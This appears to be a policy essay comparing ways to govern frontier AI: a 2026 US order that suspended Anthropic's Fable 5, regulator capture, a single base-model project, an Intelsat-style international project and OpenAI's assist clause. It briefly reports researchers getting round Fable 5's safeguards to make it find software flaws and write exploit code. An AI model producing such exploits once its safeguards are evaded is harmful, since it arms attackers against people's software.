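The United States began to block releases in 2026 without a law of this kind. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

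The US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market soon after Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June. Anthropic had also given selected defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a letter it received on 12 June. The government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

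The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had made the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also quotes an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had seen the Amazon report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to its findings.

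Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

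On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, though there was no formal order. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had also begun choosing which organisations got early access. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

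The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

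Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could read it.

The episode showed that a government can stop a release within hours, which no voluntary commitment between developers has achieved. But a secret standard is hard to design for, and unpredictable blocking weakens the incentive to take care. In the payoff table, if the government blocks half of all careless models, A expects 35 from cutting safety while B takes care. If the government also blocks more than 30% of careful models, A expects less than 35 from taking care, so A again does better by cutting safety.

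### Who controls the regulator

The main objection to a single regulator is that someone may capture it. The standard example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei takes as his model. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push its nose down because of one faulty sensor. After a crash killed 189 people in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the unrepaired design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that.

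Politicians can capture a regulator too. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the June order was further punishment, though the evidence is circumstantial. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but worries more about what secrecy allows, such as a president giving one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the other. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as part of a habit of governing by executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking.

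Secrecy can also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials had previewed it to selected companies and mostly left out small and open-source developers.

Anthropic replies that the government should have the power to block under a law with clear limits. In its framework, it suggests that the agency should have to go to court, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of risk. The June order would probably have failed the last requirement, since it rested on a single narrow bypass and named only one company's models.

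A rule that stops the agency from acting on its own assessment protects developers from politicians, but it can also leave the public less protected, because a lenient evaluator can prevent the agency from acting at all. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, with money from a common fund. China's early grounding of the 737 MAX suggests that having several national regulators would also help, since one can act before the others. But no regulator could withdraw a model whose weights were already public, because no one would still control it.

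### One project for base models, many companies for products

Another arrangement develops Cotton-Barratt's hybrid, in which one project trains the most powerful models and many companies adapt them. The project would do all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Its only other work would be to test the model for catastrophic risks and, optionally, to train it further for those tests or to help with its own research. More than five companies would fine-tune the model, build products, sell access and check the safety of particular uses.

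The law would forbid anyone else in the bloc from increasing the computing power used in pre-training, and outside monitors would watch the project. No domestic rival could therefore overtake it during pre-training, although foreign developers could still race it. Its leaders could delay a model without losing domestic customers to another one. The companies would still compete on price and quality. Because the project could not sell products or lobby politicians, it would have less power than a full monopoly.

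These limits on the project might not hold. It would have the strongest AI in the country, including agents that do research, and its monitors might have only weaker models to check it with. The government could also decide to use the project for military work after all if a foreign rival was close to catching up.

Limits on which businesses a monopoly may enter can hold for decades, even while the monopoly abuses its power in the business it is allowed to run. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to stay out of most other businesses and to license its existing patents, many of them free of charge. A court could enforce the settlement, and AT&T kept out of the general computer market for more than two decades. But it used its control of local lines to hinder rivals in long-distance calls, so the government sued again in 1974 and eventually broke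 the company up.

A technical difficulty is that models now gain much of their ability after pre-training, especially from reinforcement learning. If the companies are allowed to do large-scale post-training, they can race each other at that stage and create dangerous abilities that the project never tested. If they aren't, the project has to do that training itself, which makes it more like an ordinary monopoly.

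The companies also need some way to use the model. Suppose each organisation that holds the weights has an independent 10% yearly chance of losing them to spies. If the project keeps a copy and gives copies to six companies, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 52%. If the project keeps the only copy and lets the companies use it on the project's computers, the chance is 10%, but the project can then see what the companies are doing and cut any of them off.

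### An international project modelled on Intelsat

The project could instead belong to several governments, so that none could use it alone. Forethought models its proposal on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. The founders of an "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later, and Taiwan could join as "Chinese Taipei".

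Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan for an international project in which the United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later members and investors could buy 23%. The last 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that had not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. According to the series, giving other countries influence over only a few decisions should make the plan less bureaucratic and easier for the United States to accept.

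Those few decisions include which company builds the AI, what principles it must follow, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. In Forethought's summary, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block it, but in its draft treaty a decision needs only two-thirds of the votes.

This difference could remove the main check on American power. Companies may buy shares but not vote. If they bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on offer, and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would own 52 of the remaining 78 points, exactly two-thirds. It could then choose the AI's principles by itself under the draft treaty, though not under the rule in the summary. Neither version lists pausing training as a major decision, so the United States could order or refuse a pause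 alone.

Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved and inspectors confirmed that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Half of the project's computers would be outside the United States, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Each founder's leaders would also have access to switches that could shut the computers down. If each of nine governments had a 5% chance per year of using a switch by mistake or for political gain, the chance of at least one such shutdown in a given year would be 37%. Forethought doubts that Washington would accept the switches, and mentions an alternative in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

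States that refuse to join are a bigger problem. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. The rival network did Intelsat no harm, but a second AGI project could restart the race. China would also gain little by staying out and obeying the rules. Half of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing is divided by population and the other half equally, so China would receive about 0.9% of the project.

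Forethought replies that countries outside the project would also get access to its models and promises that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Under its plan, a country that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. The founders control much of the equipment for making advanced chips, which makes that threat credible, though Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would not be a founder. The same control gives the allies some power over the United States if it prefers to go alone. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips.

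This reply depends on how well export controls work. If China can build AGI with the chips it has, by distilling American models or finding more efficient methods, excluding it from trade may only make it hurry. The project would then end the race among its members but not the more dangerous race with China.

Forethought tentatively supports the plan, but the note's author has since become more hesitant, partly because they now think it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Forethought does not plan to develop the idea further.

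### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Developers could also centralise the last stage of the work themselves. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

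If OpenAI kept the promise, a strong competitor would leave the race when haste was most dangerous, and the leading project would gain OpenAI's computers and researchers. The promise does not restrain competition in the years before then. It binds only OpenAI, which also decides whether another project has met the conditions.

A company is unlikely to admit that a rival has met these conditions. OpenAI's leaders would have to accept that the rival shared their values, that it was careful enough, that it was really building AGI and that it would probably succeed within two years. If they had a 70% chance of conceding each point, independently of the others, they would have only a 24% chance of conceding all four. Conceding would also mean giving up the most valuable product in the company's history, and investors and employees with shares would press them to find a reason to refuse.

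OpenAI was still publishing the Charter in 2025, but its behaviour since then gives little sign that it is guided by the promise to stop competing. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Anthropic was at least level with OpenAI. Altman agreed to pace frontier development and host evaluators, but did not offer to stop competing. He could reasonably answer that the promise's condition is not met when two companies are level, since neither is clearly going to build AGI first.

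An outside panel could judge the trigger instead. OpenAI and Microsoft made a similar agreement in October 2025, under which independent experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Predicting a rival's success two years ahead is harder than examining a finished system, so the companies would need to choose measurable signs in advance. They could also promise each other a share of the winner's profits. Like the windfall clause, this would make losing less painful.

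Even then, competition law could prevent this. OpenAI can leave a market on its own, but an agreement with Anthropic to stop competing in return for shares could be an illegal deal between rivals, or a merger that regulators would want to review. If the promise worked, it would create a single project with no public charter, controlled by whichever company happened to be ahead.

### How the arrangements compare

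The table assumes that each arrangement takes effect roughly as designed, except for the American practice, which it describes as it stood in autumn 2026.

| Arrangement | Competition for first place | Worst performer | Agreement on a standard | Erosion | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with a legal power to block | Skipping tests pays less, but speed still pays | Improves developers within reach; misses foreign and small ones | Law sets the duties, but developers may still write their own frameworks | Slower, because weakening the law takes a public decision; capture is the main danger | Limited if courts can overrule the regulator |
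| American practice in 2026 | Delays some releases without a common pace | Can stop a closed American model; cannot recall published weights | Officials decide, but the public and many developers cannot see the standard | Easy, since officials can change a secret rule unnoticed | High, because the president's officials decide without a specific law |
| One base-model project | Ends within the bloc for pre-training; may move to later training | One base model to test, but any adapter could weaken its safeguards | One body decides for base models | Depends on monitors with weaker AI than the project has | High, though below a full monopoly while the limits hold |
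| Intelsat-style project | Ends among members; may intensify with states outside | Few or no rival projects among members; no control over states that refuse | Needs a treaty, then two-thirds of the votes | Harder if several founders must approve a release | Shared between states, with the United States dominant |
| OpenAI's assist clause | Ends between two companies, and only near the finish | Removes one competitor, careful or not | Avoids bargaining over a standard, but not over the trigger | Very easy, because OpenAI judges its own promise | Rises, because the leader gains a rival's resources |
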